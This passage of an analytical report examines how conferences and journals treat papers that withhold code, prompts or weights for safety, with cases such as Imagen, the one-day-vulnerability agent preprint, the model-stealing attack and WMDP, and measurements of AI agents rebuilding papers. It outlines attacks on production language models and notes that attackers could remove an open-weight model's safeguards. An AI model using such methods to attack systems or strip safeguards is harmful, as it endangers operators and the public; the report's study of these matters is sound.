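ICLR accepted 32.7 percent of submissions with an average score between 5 and 6, the range that Jung and colleagues call borderline. The overall acceptance rates imply that about 56 percent of all submissions shared something. If borderline papers shared at the same rate, and if sharing caused the whole 11.4-point gap and helped papers of every score equally, their chances of acceptance would have been about 38 percent with shared material and 26 percent without. About one in nine borderline papers that shared nothing would then have been rejected for that reason.

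If releasing code raises the chance of acceptance by 2.5 percentage points, a paper would have about a 34 percent chance with code and 31 percent without, and withholding code would lead to one more rejection for every forty papers. If the whole gap exists because well-prepared groups are more likely to release code, withholding it would lead to no extra rejections.

The effect on borderline papers could also be larger than the average effect, as it was for AI-assisted reviews, because excellent and hopeless papers get the same decision either way. But in the 11-point case, most borderline papers with shared material would still be rejected. Luck has a larger effect than this, since in the 2014 NeurIPS experiment one committee rejected 57 percent of the papers that the other accepted.

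It is harder to tell whether the 0.30 gap in reproducibility scores affects acceptance. For a paper with three reviewers, the gap is slightly less than the 0.33 drop in the average when one reviewer lowers their score by a point. If a reviewer took a point off the overall score, a borderline paper could be rejected. But reviewers scored reproducibility separately, and there is no published estimate of how much that score influences the overall one.

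### What this implies for withholding on safety grounds

None of these datasets records why authors did not release their code, so any penalty for withholding it on safety grounds has to be inferred from papers whose authors mostly had other reasons. On the language conferences' form, authors could answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable". Jung and colleagues looked only at whether authors had provided anything.

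Many of the reasons authors give for not releasing code have nothing to do with danger. *Sparse High Rank Adapters* (2024) answers "no" on the NeurIPS checklist because legal approval to release the code is pending. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) cites pending approval from its authors' institution. Hicsonmez and his colleagues mention security as one reason companies keep software private, but group it with legal obstacles and keeping an advantage over competitors.

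Even a severe penalty for papers that withhold code for safety reasons would barely change averages like these. If one in a hundred papers without code withheld it because it was dangerous, and this lowered those papers' chances of acceptance by 20 percentage points, the acceptance rate for all papers without code would fall by only 0.2 points.

Reviewers might well be more lenient with authors who withhold hazardous details than with others who don't release code. An ICML 2019 area chair wrote in a blog post, *ICML 2019 encouraged code submission. That is great!* (2019), that some form of reproducibility is important "absent a compelling reason not to submit code", and a risk of serious harm is among the most compelling reasons. But a paper on attacks may depend far more on its withheld prompts than an ordinary paper does on its training script. Hicsonmez and his colleagues would excuse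 authors with a good justification from the checks they propose, though they expect that reviewers may still give less weight to experiments on private data.

It is hard to tell from public records whether the reason for withholding code affects a paper's chance of acceptance. NeurIPS publishes accepted papers with their authors' justifications for missing code, but most rejected papers stay private, so nobody can calculate an acceptance rate for each reason from these records. ICLR publishes rejected papers too, but doesn't require authors to explain why code is missing.

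Researchers could test whether the reason for withholding code affects review scores with a fairly cheap experiment that would not have to interfere with a real conference. They could give experienced reviewers the same paper without its code, telling some that the code is dangerous and others that it is proprietary or not ready. However, the reviewers would know that their scores would not affect a real decision, so they might be more generous than usual.

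### Other ways to lose out

Withholding code can hurt a paper in ways other than lowering its score, and acceptance figures are a poor measure of those harms.

Reviewers may ask for more evidence when a paper comes without code. In 2019, ICML told authors that it expected to accept credible papers without code, but that code would give them "an extra chance" to clarify anything unclear. Authors who can't share code need to offer something else. For the paper about twelve vulnerable chatbots, this could be a separate success rate for each chatbot or a fuller explanation of how the authors judged the answers.

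Hicsonmez and his colleagues propose that authors submit their training run records, the model's outputs and the scoring code. In a test with five experienced reviewers, checking a short scoring script took about five minutes, and a longer one took 45 minutes to an hour. Hicsonmez's team argues that run records rarely raise security concerns. Outputs raise more, because a chatbot's answers to successful attack prompts may be as dangerous as the prompts. Authors could send reviewers the score for each answer without the text, but then the reviewers could check only the arithmetic.

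Some papers are ineligible for a track or a badge regardless of what reviewers think of them. The NeurIPS rules on access to datasets are the clearest example. Authors who know they can't comply may never submit, and the studies of acceptance rates don't count papers that were never submitted. Missing out on a badge is much less serious because badges are usually awarded after acceptance. At NAACL 2022, 24.3 percent of papers earned a badge for open-source code, so most papers didn't have one. ICML offered a similar reward in 2019, which was more visibility for papers with code.

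Finally, researchers can still discount a paper's claims after it is accepted. Hicsonmez and his colleagues know researchers who refuse to compare their methods with any that lack public code. They also found that papers with code had more than twice as many citations on average, though the strength of the groups that release code may also explain this. Under their proposal, conferences would publish the result of the reviewers' checks with each paper, and later authors could give more prominence to results that had passed. Discounting unchecked results can be fair even to authors with an excellent reason for withholding code, because the reason doesn't make the results easier to check.

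## How venues have treated papers that withheld material for safety

Acceptance rates can't show how papers that withheld material for safety fared, so the best evidence is a handful of well-known cases. Most of them went well for the authors. NeurIPS gave one paper an award, ICML chose another for a talk, and the sharpest criticism came from outsiders after publication. But these cases are well known partly because they went well, and rejected papers are much harder to find.

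### Image and speech generators that stayed private

*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) presented Imagen, a Google system that turns a written description into a picture, in the main track of NeurIPS 2022. It reported an FID score of 7.27 for Imagen, compared with 10.39 for OpenAI's DALL-E 2. FID is a standard measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles real ones, and lower scores are better. Human raters also preferred Imagen's pictures to those of the other systems compared.

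Google released neither the code nor a public demo of Imagen. On the project's website, *Imagen*, Google Research cites the risk of misuse first and then the risk of bias. Part of the training data came from LAION-400M, a collection scraped from the web that contains pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. In Google's preliminary tests, the model tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. Google planned to look for a form of release that would allow outside audits without unrestricted public access.

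Visitors to the website can choose from a short menu of phrases and see the resulting images, such as a raccoon in a cowboy hat playing a guitar, but they can't calculate the FID score or repeat the tests for bias. Bias was one of Google's reasons for withholding the model, but without access nobody outside the company could measure how serious it was.

The paper withheld an entire system, giving safety as the reason, and still won one of the conference's main honors, an Outstanding Paper award (NeurIPS, 2022). The award doesn't show that the conference found this reason convincing. The judges may have thought that the text explained the method well enough, or they may not have minded that the code was missing.

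A year later, NeurIPS accepted a similar paper from Meta. *Voicebox* (Le, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) described a speech generator, trained on more than 50,000 hours of recordings, that can read a text aloud in someone's voice from a sample of it. The paper reported a word error rate of 1.9 percent, against 5.9 percent for an earlier system called VALL-E, and a closer resemblance to the original speaker.

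Meta withheld both the Voicebox model and its code. In its ethics statement, which a researcher's website reproduces under the title *AI Speech Research*, Meta cited "the risks of misuse" and described the decision as temporary. As partial substitutes, Meta posted audio samples and explained in the paper how it built a classifier to tell Voicebox's output from real speech.

It makes sense to describe a detector alongside a generator that could imitate people, but outsiders can't test the detector properly without the generator. They can't make new fakes to try it on, so they have only the samples that Meta selected.

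In both cases the companies withheld everything that anyone could run, and the main track accepted the paper. This fits the NeurIPS checklist, which lets authors answer "no" on code if they give a reason.

### A prompt that readers had to ask for

In early 2024, a group at the University of Illinois released two preprints about language-model agents, which are language models connected to tools so they can carry out multi-step tasks. The first was about breaking into test websites. The second, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), was about software flaws that are already public but many users have not yet patched.

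The researchers collected 15 such flaws, 14 of them from CVE, a public catalog of software vulnerabilities. They gave an agent a description of each flaw and five attempts to exploit it. With GPT-4 as its language model, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws at least once, and 40 percent of its attempts succeeded. Nine other models and two standard scanning programs exploited none of them. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one flaw.

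Fang and colleagues removed the agent's prompt from the public manuscript and offered to provide it on request. They gave ethical reasons and said that they had informed OpenAI before publication, and that OpenAI had explicitly asked them not to release the prompt. They also argued that many papers leave out such details, including the GPT-3 paper, which won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2020. They did list the flaws, the agent's tools, the average number of steps and the cost of each run.

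The missing prompt may matter a great deal. Fang and colleagues wrote that another group's agent seemed to do much worse than theirs, but that the difference was hard to explain because the details weren't public. They guessed that the prompt largely explained it. If they were right, readers of their own paper lack the detail that best explains its result.

Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, criticized both preprints. In February, Rohlf (2024) objected in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* that the first barely described its test websites, withheld its prompts and background documents, and made no comparison with existing tools. The April preprint did include a comparison with two scanners, but the scanners couldn't test for several of the flaws.

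Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, criticized the April preprint because its agent could search the web. He found working exploits online for 11 of the flaws. Most of these exploits were only a few lines long, and the official vulnerability database linked to them. He concluded that GPT-4 had probably looked up the answers and adapted them. That would be useful automation, but much less alarming than working out an attack from a description.

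To guard against memorization, Fang and colleagues included eleven flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent exploited nine of them. The model is therefore unlikely to have memorized the attacks, but it could still have found them online.

The experiment without descriptions doesn't settle the matter either. Success fell from 87 percent to 7 percent, which Fang and colleagues took to mean that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting one. The same drop would occur if the description mainly helped the agent search for a published exploit. Rohlf's explanation is favored by one detail: without the description, GPT-4 still correctly identified the flaw in five cases, a third of the total, but exploited only one of them. It should have done better if exploiting a known flaw were easier than finding it, though the agent's limited memory for long tasks could also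 have reduced its success.

Rohlf could not check his explanation because the researchers had released no code, data or model outputs. He doesn't mention asking for the prompt, which alone would not have shown what the agent looked up. A record of the agent's searches would have let him check his explanation, as would a second experiment with web search turned off. The researchers could have reported the result of that experiment in one line without publishing anything hazardous. A reviewer who accepted the reason for withholding the prompt could still have asked for that result.

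Rohlf also disputed the safety reason for withholding, arguing that release would put nobody at risk, that attackers should be assumed to have similar tools already, and that secrecy mostly deprives defenders of them. His argument is strong for the exploits, since most were public, but that doesn't show that an agent that applies them automatically would be harmless. His broader view that AI models were not dangerous for cybersecurity was about the models of early 2024, and it is irrelevant to whether the preprint had enough evidence for its claims.

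All of this took place among readers of preprints, so it doesn't show how a conference would have reacted. A later paper from the group, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2026), did go through review and appeared as a long paper at EACL 2026. Its seven authors include all four from the April preprint. It tests a team of agents on 14 real flaws that the agents were not told about beforehand, and reports up to 4.3 times the success of earlier agents.

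The abstract does not mention any release of code or prompts. In the published checklist, Zhu and colleagues ticked the question about limitations but left blank the question about potential risks and every question about artifacts, experiments, human annotators and AI assistants.

These blanks probably exist because somebody skipped most of the form or the answers were lost before publication. Secrecy is a less likely explanation, since the paper presents a benchmark and experiments on it, and leaving the question about experiments unanswered would hide nothing. Whatever the reason, EACL published a paper about attacking software without a recorded answer on risk, even though ACL Rolling Review warns authors that repeated omissions can lead to rejection without review. That is evidence of loose enforcement, but it shows very little about whether EACL's reviewers would accept a safety reason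 for withholding material.

### Two ICML papers that withheld less

Two papers at ICML 2024 show how authors can keep back a small hazardous part and leave the rest open to checking.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), shows that outsiders could learn facts about the inner structure of commercial language models through ordinary paid queries. These include a model's hidden dimension, a measure of its width that roughly indicates its overall size. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, published the hidden dimensions of three older OpenAI models but withheld those of two GPT-3.5 versions at OpenAI's request.

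Carlini and colleagues published the full method of *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) after giving the affected companies time to respond. According to their blog post of the same name, they built a working version in November 2023 and notified the companies in December. They waited the customary 90 days, Google and then OpenAI changed their services, and the paper came out in March. They defended publishing the method by arguing that the weakness existed whether or not they reported it, and that another group had found it independently.

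Readers who can't see the two missing numbers still have two reasons to believe the result. OpenAI confirmed that the numbers were correct, which only it could do as the owner of the models, though one of its employees was also an author. More importantly, the researchers had tested the method on six open models whose dimensions are public, so anyone can repeat those tests. The results were off by at most one for five of the models, and the researchers traced the larger error in the sixth to a peculiarity of that model.

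Readers still have to take some of the paper's claims on trust. According to one passage, the more ambitious version of the attack, which recovers actual weights, succeeded against all five OpenAI models, but the results table marks it as not carried out on three of them, to protect the weights. The researchers deleted the data they had extracted from the models, so outsiders can't resolve the discrepancy from the original records.

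Safety also may not have been the main reason for the asterisks, since the missing numbers would have interested a competitor as much as an attacker. Carlini and colleagues observe that companies cite both competition and safety to defend secrecy about their models. The researchers considered it harmless to publish the dimensions of the three older models because OpenAI had retired them.

ICML does not seem to have penalized the paper by Carlini and colleagues for omitting two numbers. It selected the paper for an oral presentation, which it offers to only a small share of accepted papers. The method was complete and testable without the numbers, so reviewers had little to object to.

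*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 3,668 multiple-choice questions that estimate how much a language model knows about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The researchers removed sensitive material and made the questions and code public.

They managed this by not asking about the most dangerous knowledge. The questions instead cover topics that lead up to it, are closely related to it or form one component of it. A model that knows nothing about these topics probably can't help with the dangerous ones either, and the questions would be little help to a criminal. The researchers then screened the questions as follows.

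1. Subject experts flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team excluded it immediately.
2. For biology and chemistry, where most of the concerns arose, two more experts checked every question.
3. Outside lawyers helped the team check that publication complied with US export controls, which restrict the spread of some technical information.

The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that led the project, confirms in its summary *The WMDP Benchmark* that the public dataset leaves out the questions experts judged especially hazardous. It also recommends that access to powerful models be limited to approved users, but makes no such recommendation for the benchmark.

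The paper also introduces a training method that makes a model lose the knowledge the questions test. On one small open model, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7 to 31.2 percent, where guessing would give 25, while general knowledge barely changed. Other researchers can check this result with the public questions, but it is harder to check whether those questions are a good proxy for the hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues report evidence that they are, although a full test would need the kind of material they withheld.

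ICML's reviewers therefore had a complete public dataset to assess. This resembles the solution suggested earlier for the 300 virus questions, publishing a safer benchmark. It works when a safer proxy exists, but Fang and colleagues had no obvious proxy for a prompt.

### AlphaFold 3 in *Nature*

Journals have faced the same dispute. AlphaFold 3 is a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins together with other molecules, such as DNA. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 without the code, although DeepMind had released the code for AlphaFold 2, and publicly defended that decision. Scientists could instead use a web server, for non-commercial purposes only.

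Structural biologists were exchanging emails within an hour about claims they could neither test nor reproduce, according to *AlphaFold 3 angst* in the biotechnology news outlet GEN. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) quotes the letter's complaint that the paper came without code "or even executables", which are programs that others could run without seeing how they work.

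*Nature*'s editors replied on May 22 with two arguments. They said that publishing peer-reviewed work from private companies helps researchers share and verify knowledge, and that under the journal's policy the editors decide whether authors must release all of their code. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece from ASBMB, an American society of biochemists, recounts and rejects both arguments. It objects that nobody can verify research without the tools to do so, and that *Nature* had made an exception for a large company. It argues that DeepMind should have posted the work as a preprint until everything was ready.

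Both sides were partly right about verification. Biologists could submit proteins to the server and compare its predictions with laboratory results, and enough comparisons would expose a badly exaggerated claim. But users could not run the system on the large numbers of molecules needed to repeat the paper's main tests.

DeepMind had promised a later release in a post on X, which the opinion piece dismissed as vague and not binding. It kept the promise six months after publication, and IndiaAI (2024) reported that scientists could download the code for non-commercial use from November 11. Access to the weights was gated. In *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, a message to a software mailing list, Goddard (2024) noted that users had to submit a form and wait two or three days for approval. The protest may have hastened the release, but it's hard to be sure.

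The public dispute over AlphaFold 3 was mainly about verification and fairness, and misuse was at most a background concern, so it isn't a direct precedent for withholding hazardous material. Imagen's treatment at NeurIPS still looks generous by comparison. More than a thousand biologists protested over AlphaFold 3 even though they had a working server, while Imagen won an award even though NeurIPS attendees could only try it with preset phrases. One likely reason is that biologists wanted to use AlphaFold 3 in their own work and remembered getting the code for AlphaFold 2. Critics could also accuse *Nature* of bending its code policy, whereas NeurIPS had told authors in advance that "no" was an acceptable answer about releasing code.

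### Why rejected papers are missing from the record

Every paper above appeared at a well-known venue or attracted a lot of attention as a preprint. There does not seem to be a documented case of a machine learning conference rejecting a paper because it withheld something for safety. This is not very reassuring, because at most conferences such a rejection would be nearly impossible to find.

NeurIPS publishes a rejected paper and its reviews only if the authors choose to. Suppose that a conference accepts a share *a* of the papers that withhold hazardous material, and that a share *q* of the rejected authors choose publication. Among the cases that outsiders can see, the share of acceptances is then

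a / (a + (1 − a) × q)

If the conference accepts 25 percent of these papers and 5 percent of the rejected authors opt in, acceptances make up 87 percent of the visible cases. If much harsher reviewers accept only 10 percent, acceptances still make up 69 percent. With 40 such papers, an outsider would see about ten acceptances and one or two rejections in the first case, and four acceptances and about two rejections in the second. These numbers are invented, but they show that most of the visible cases could be acceptances even if reviewers severely penalized withholding.

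Fame makes the bias worse. People remember Imagen because it won an award and Google made it. An unknown group whose paper was turned down over a missing appendix has little reason to publicize the rejection. It may well revise the paper and submit it elsewhere, and if the next conference accepts it, only the acceptance is recorded. Other authors may decide their material is too sensitive for peer review and never submit.

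ICLR should be the best place to look because it has the most complete record, including rejected papers, but a search would find only papers whose authors volunteered a safety reason for withholding material. Rejections are also hard to attribute to one cause. If an area chair lists weak comparisons, unclear writing and missing prompts, readers can't tell whether the paper would have been accepted with the prompts. ICLR also makes uploaded code public along with the paper, which gives authors with hazardous material a good reason to submit elsewhere, so it may have few of the relevant papers.

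Nobody seems to have collected reviewers' responses to papers that withheld material for safety, and there is especially little on cases from 2025 and 2026. A patient researcher could search ICLR submissions for statements that an artifact was withheld because of possible misuse, then read what the reviewers and area chairs wrote about it. They could do the same for accepted NeurIPS papers such as Imagen and Voicebox, whose reviews are public, to see whether reviewers accepted the reason or ignored it. The reviews of the EACL paper might be in ACL Rolling Review's public dataset.

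Published papers can also mislead in the other direction, because reviewers may have seen more than the public. Fang and colleagues mention withholding the prompt from "a public version of the manuscript", which suggests that a fuller version existed. A group could share its prompts confidentially with NeurIPS reviewers and leave them out of the final paper. Readers would then think the paper was accepted without the prompts, although the reviewers had inspected them.

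### Whether companies got better treatment

The cases in the table seem to favor large companies. Google and Meta withheld entire systems and NeurIPS accepted both papers, while the researchers who withheld least mostly worked at or with universities.

| Paper | Who withheld material | What was missing at publication | What outsiders could test | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | Google | Model, code and open demo | Almost nothing | NeurIPS 2022, with an award |
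| Voicebox | Meta | Model and code | Almost nothing | NeurIPS 2023 |
| One-day vulnerabilities | A university group | Prompt, code and outputs | The same flaws, with an agent of their own | Preprint, 2024 |
| *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* | Google DeepMind, OpenAI and universities | Two model dimensions | The full method, on open models | ICML 2024, as an oral |
| *The WMDP Benchmark* | A consortium led by a nonprofit | Questions that experts flagged | The public questions and code | ICML 2024 |
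| AlphaFold 3 | Google DeepMind | Code and weights | Single predictions, through a server | *Nature*, 2024 |

Six papers can't establish favoritism, though. None of them is a university paper that withheld a whole system and went through review at NeurIPS, so the obvious comparison is missing. Imagen and Voicebox also reported very strong results, and reviewers might have been just as forgiving of a university with the same results. Few universities could have trained systems on that scale, so the question is hard to test.

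Anonymous review should prevent favoritism, but it gives weak protection in cases like these because reviewers can often guess that a very large and expensive model comes from one of a few companies. They may then trust the numbers more, because a false claim would do more damage to a company's reputation, or they may accept the missing material because they are used to companies releasing nothing. A small group with an equally good reason to withhold material would not benefit from either.

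Companies' second advantage is that they can influence what other people publish. OpenAI asked both the Illinois group and the model-stealing group to withhold something, and both agreed. The model-stealing researchers needed OpenAI's permission to run their attack on its models, so they could hardly refuse. In return, OpenAI confirmed that their numbers were right. The Illinois preprint reports only the request, which supports the claim that the prompt was sensitive but doesn't confirm the 87 percent figure.

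A vendor's request to withhold details is useful evidence for a reviewer because the vendor knows the product well. But the vendor also has an interest in keeping embarrassing details unpublished, and a conference that accepted every such request would give companies a veto over research on their own products. ICML's decision on the model-stealing paper came nowhere near giving OpenAI that veto, since OpenAI asked for only two numbers to be withheld and the researchers published everything else that mattered.

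### Whether any venue has settled the question

Machine learning conferences have written rules that leave room for withholding hazardous details, and they have made decisions on individual papers that did so, but none appears to have issued a general ruling. Accepting one such paper doesn't bind the next year's reviewers.

Authors treat these decisions as precedents anyway. Fang and colleagues cited the GPT-3 award to show that withholding their own material followed best practice, but in doing so they treated a prize for scientific merit as approval of a publication policy. A later group could cite Imagen in the same way. The argument has some force, because it would be odd for a conference to honor one paper that withheld material and then reject another merely for doing so. But the cases are rarely the same. GPT-3 and Imagen were large trained systems that demonstrated new abilities,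 while the Illinois preprint's main claim depended on what an agent did with a particular prompt and a web search.

*Nature* came closest to a general statement, saying that the editors decide. The arrangement at *Science* for the study of redesigned toxins also applied only to that paper. Journal editors can spend several months negotiating such terms with a group whose identity they know. Conference chairs have thousands of anonymous submissions and a fixed decision date, so in practice the judgment falls to whichever three or four reviewers are assigned the paper.

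## How much protection withholding gives once a paper is public

Even if authors withhold their code or prompts, readers of the published paper learn that something works and roughly how. Some of them can rebuild the missing part. Withholding therefore mostly delays people rather than stopping them, and it delays an unskilled person longer than a well-equipped laboratory.

### What an outsider has to rebuild

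The times in the table are rough judgments, not measurements. They assume a competent person or group that has the rest of the paper.

| What is missing | What someone needs to rebuild it | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| A detail in the text, such as a setting | Knowledge of the field and enough trials to find a value that works | Days or weeks, but longer if the detail is the main idea |
| Prompts | Access to a similar chatbot and some persistence | Days or weeks |
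| Code | Programming skill and a full description of the method | Days or weeks |
| Data | The same sources, or a way to produce equivalent data | Days for web pages, possibly forever for private records or laboratory measurements |
| Weights | Code, data and enough computing power to repeat the training | Hours for a small model, months or more for a very large one |

Withholding prompts gives little protection because an attacker gets immediate feedback. Someone who reads that a certain style of prompt breaks twelve of fifteen chatbots can write a few dozen in that style and see which ones work. They don't need to recover the original wording or match the published success rate.

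The protection from withholding varies most for data. Other groups can scrape web data again, but they can't work out unpublished laboratory results from a description of the experiment. Even a group with the code for Meta's speech model Voicebox could not retrain it without a similar collection of recordings.

The cost of replacing weights depends on the size of the model. Take a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and assume that an H100, a graphics processor widely used for AI, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. One training run would then take

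10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 7 million processor-hours

or about $14 million at $2 an hour, before paying for staff, data or failed attempts. That is out of reach for most criminals, though not for a government or a large company. Many research papers use models that cost a few hundred dollars to train, and withholding those weights protects little if the code and data are public.

### GPT-2's staged release

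In 2019, OpenAI tried to gain time by releasing GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in stages. The model came in four sizes, from 124 million weights to 1.5 billion. OpenAI announced it in February but released only the smallest version. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the company worried people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. OpenAI released the second size in May, the third in August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement.

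OpenAI used the delay to study the risks. It gave four research organizations access to the larger models, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. One studied how terrorists might use GPT-2, and another studied how easily its text fooled people. In August, OpenAI still planned to release the largest model within a few months, but a partner's findings or malicious use of the third size could change that plan.

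Some researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated GPT-2's dangers. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the attempt at a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create the first ones. That is a reasonable defense of the exercise whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous.

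Students rebuilt the model before OpenAI's full release. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, made a replica and intended to publish it, but decided against it after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that this was possible. Withholding the largest model therefore stopped a few determined students for less than nine months.

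By November, Solaiman and colleagues no longer considered "security through obscurity" a valid strategy, because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released smaller versions, and motivated people could replicate the rest.

The two student projects also show why restraint by most researchers may not be enough. Once any capable group publishes a replica, people with no skill can download it. If *n* groups can rebuild something and each independently publishes with probability *p*, the chance that it stays private is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 10 percent, this is 35 percent for ten groups and 4 percent for thirty. Real groups aren't independent, since they talk to each other, and a conversation changed Leahy's mind. But withholding works best when few groups can rebuild the work, which depends on the cost in the table above.

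### Releasing a generator so that others can detect it

*Defending Against Neural Fake News*, a 2019 NeurIPS paper, supported a different response to the same threat. It introduced Grover, a model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington that could both write fake news articles and recognize them. The paper reported that the best existing detectors, trained on 5,000 Grover articles, told the model's output from real news with 73 percent accuracy. Its central finding was that the best models for generating fake news were also the best at detecting it, which would mean that a lab that withholds a generator also withholds the best defense against it.

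The finding is a good argument for giving detection researchers access but a weaker one for giving everyone access, and Grover's developers released the model in stages. Samples of a model's output may also be enough for a defender. In May 2019, six months before it released the full GPT-2, OpenAI published a dataset of text written by all four sizes of the model. When it released the largest, OpenAI reported that larger models' text was harder to detect, but that training a detector on such text made the detector more accurate and more robust. A company can supply samples like these while keeping the generator private, but outsiders then can't produce new samples to test for weaknesses. Voicebox's detector had the same limitation.

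### How long other models stayed closed

A competitor can end the protection by developing a similar model independently. Google kept Imagen private in 2022, but Stability AI introduced its own image generator, Stable Diffusion, the same year. Stability AI planned to offer a hosted version first and release the weights later, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

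Stable Diffusion was a different system from Imagen and may have produced worse images. These differences would matter to a researcher checking Google's results, but not much to someone who wanted to make deceptive images without a company's filters. Withholding Imagen therefore continued to block verification after it had stopped doing much to prevent misuse.

The leak also shows that protection depends on the kind of artifact. A staged release works only if the developer controls when the next stage begins, and a single leaked copy of the weights ends that control. The barrier lasted 12 days, when it would otherwise have lasted until somebody paid for another training run.

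DeepMind itself released AlphaFold 3's code after a six-month delay, but kept stricter control of the weights, which are more expensive to rebuild. Restricting the weights more than the code makes sense whether the aim is safety or commercial advantage.

### How well AI agents rebuild papers

Programming skill is one of the main things a would-be rebuilder needs, and AI agents increasingly supply it. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, measured how well agents could rebuild 20 papers that ICML 2024 had selected for talks or special mention. The test worked like this:

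1. An agent received a paper and some clarifications from its authors, but not their code. It could search the web, except for pages that contained the authors' code or someone else's replication.
2. It had up to 12 hours and one graphics processor to write programs that repeated the paper's experiments.
3. The researchers ran the programs on a fresh machine, to separate real results from numbers the agent had simply typed in.
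4. A language model graded the outcome against a list of requirements, written with one of the paper's authors. The lists contained 8,316 requirements in total, on whether the code was correct, whether it ran and whether the results matched.

The score is the weighted share of requirements met, so 20 percent means partial progress on a typical paper, not that a fifth of the papers were finished. The best agent in the main test used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0 percent. On three of the papers, the researchers compared OpenAI's o1 with people who had or were working on a PhD in machine learning. The best of three human attempts at each paper averaged 41.4 percent after 48 hours, and o1 reached 26.6 percent. o1 led in the early hours but then barely improved.

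Scores have risen since. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, tested a team of specialized agents, which shared notes through files, on the same 20 papers. With the Chinese model GLM-5, the team scored 33.73 percent at an average cost of $12.20 per paper. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a standard coding tool scored 29.45 percent. These agents had 24 hours instead of 12, and a different model graded them, so the gain over 21.0 percent is approximate. Scores also varied widely by paper, with the team meeting 61 percent of the requirements for one and 8 percent for another.

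The most relevant experiment on withholding is *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which compares papers by what their authors released. It gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and asked them to reproduce one specific result from each, within a set tolerance. Each agent ran once per paper. The table gives the best agent's success rate for each group of papers.

| What the authors released | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
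|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41 percent |
| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 27 percent |
| Data, but no code | 33 | 15 percent |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, scored 41 percent on papers that released everything and 12 percent on papers without code. Chance would not easily explain that drop, but it could explain the smaller one when only the weights were missing. The missing code may not account for the whole gap, because the papers without code may also have been vaguer or used more awkward methods.

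In the group without code, the agents' most common mistake was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed attempts used only 29 percent of their allotted computing time on average. Agents that tested their work and kept going would probably do better on the same papers, so these rates seem more likely to rise than to stay the same. Salunkhe and colleagues also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, and three of their four agents were open-weight models that anyone can download.

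Researchers can train agents specifically to replicate papers. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) point out that a paper always leaves things out, so replicating it means guessing the missing details and testing the guesses. They removed figures from 100 well-known papers and trained a fairly small model, Faraday, to direct GPT-5.5 in recreating the figures within an hour, usually at a reduced scale. On AI-for-science papers held back from training, Faraday scored about 8 percent better than GPT-5.5 alone and 6 percent better than Claude Opus 4.8. The improvement is modest, but the training tasks were generated almost automatically, so others could make many more.

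Outside machine learning, even the newest models seldom reproduce an experiment fully. *PAPERBENCHX* (UniPat AI, 2026) covers 93 experiments from fields including computational chemistry, biology and optics, and gives agents the specialist software. The best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, earned 59 percent of the available credit on average but fully reproduced only 13 experiments. Seventy-one were not fully reproduced by any agent. Agents often built and ran a plausible simulation but failed to show that it supported the paper's claim.

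People using coding agents can already check many papers in a short time. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, describes a 19-day event in 2026 at which 1,221 participants used agents to examine 2,226 accepted papers. They fully reproduced 266 of them, or 12 percent, and verified at least one claim in about half. Missing artifacts were one of the main reasons other cases stayed unresolved. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the event's guide for agents, says the event was held partly because many papers come without code.

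### What these scores mean for someone who wants to cause harm

A score of 15 percent could overstate or understate the risk. An attacker doesn't need to match a published figure closely. An attack that works on a third of chatbots instead of the reported 80 percent would count as a failed reproduction, but an attacker could still use it. Attackers can also make many attempts. The runs in *RECLAIM* cost an average of $12.21 each, so a hundred would cost about $1,200, although an agent that fails to reproduce a paper once may well fail every time.

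However, these agents had advantages that an attacker might lack. *PaperBench* gave them clarifications from the papers' authors, and Salunkhe and colleagues told them exactly which result to aim for. The papers were also mostly harmless, whereas a company's model may refuse to rebuild a cyberattack, which would push the attacker toward an open-weight model whose safeguards they can remove. None of these tests measured success on a paper whose authors had withheld the hazardous part.

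### Why code is a weaker barrier than data or weights

If agents keep improving, withheld code will lose most of its value as protection. Many different programs can carry out the same method, and a clear description in the paper contains most of what an agent needs to write one.

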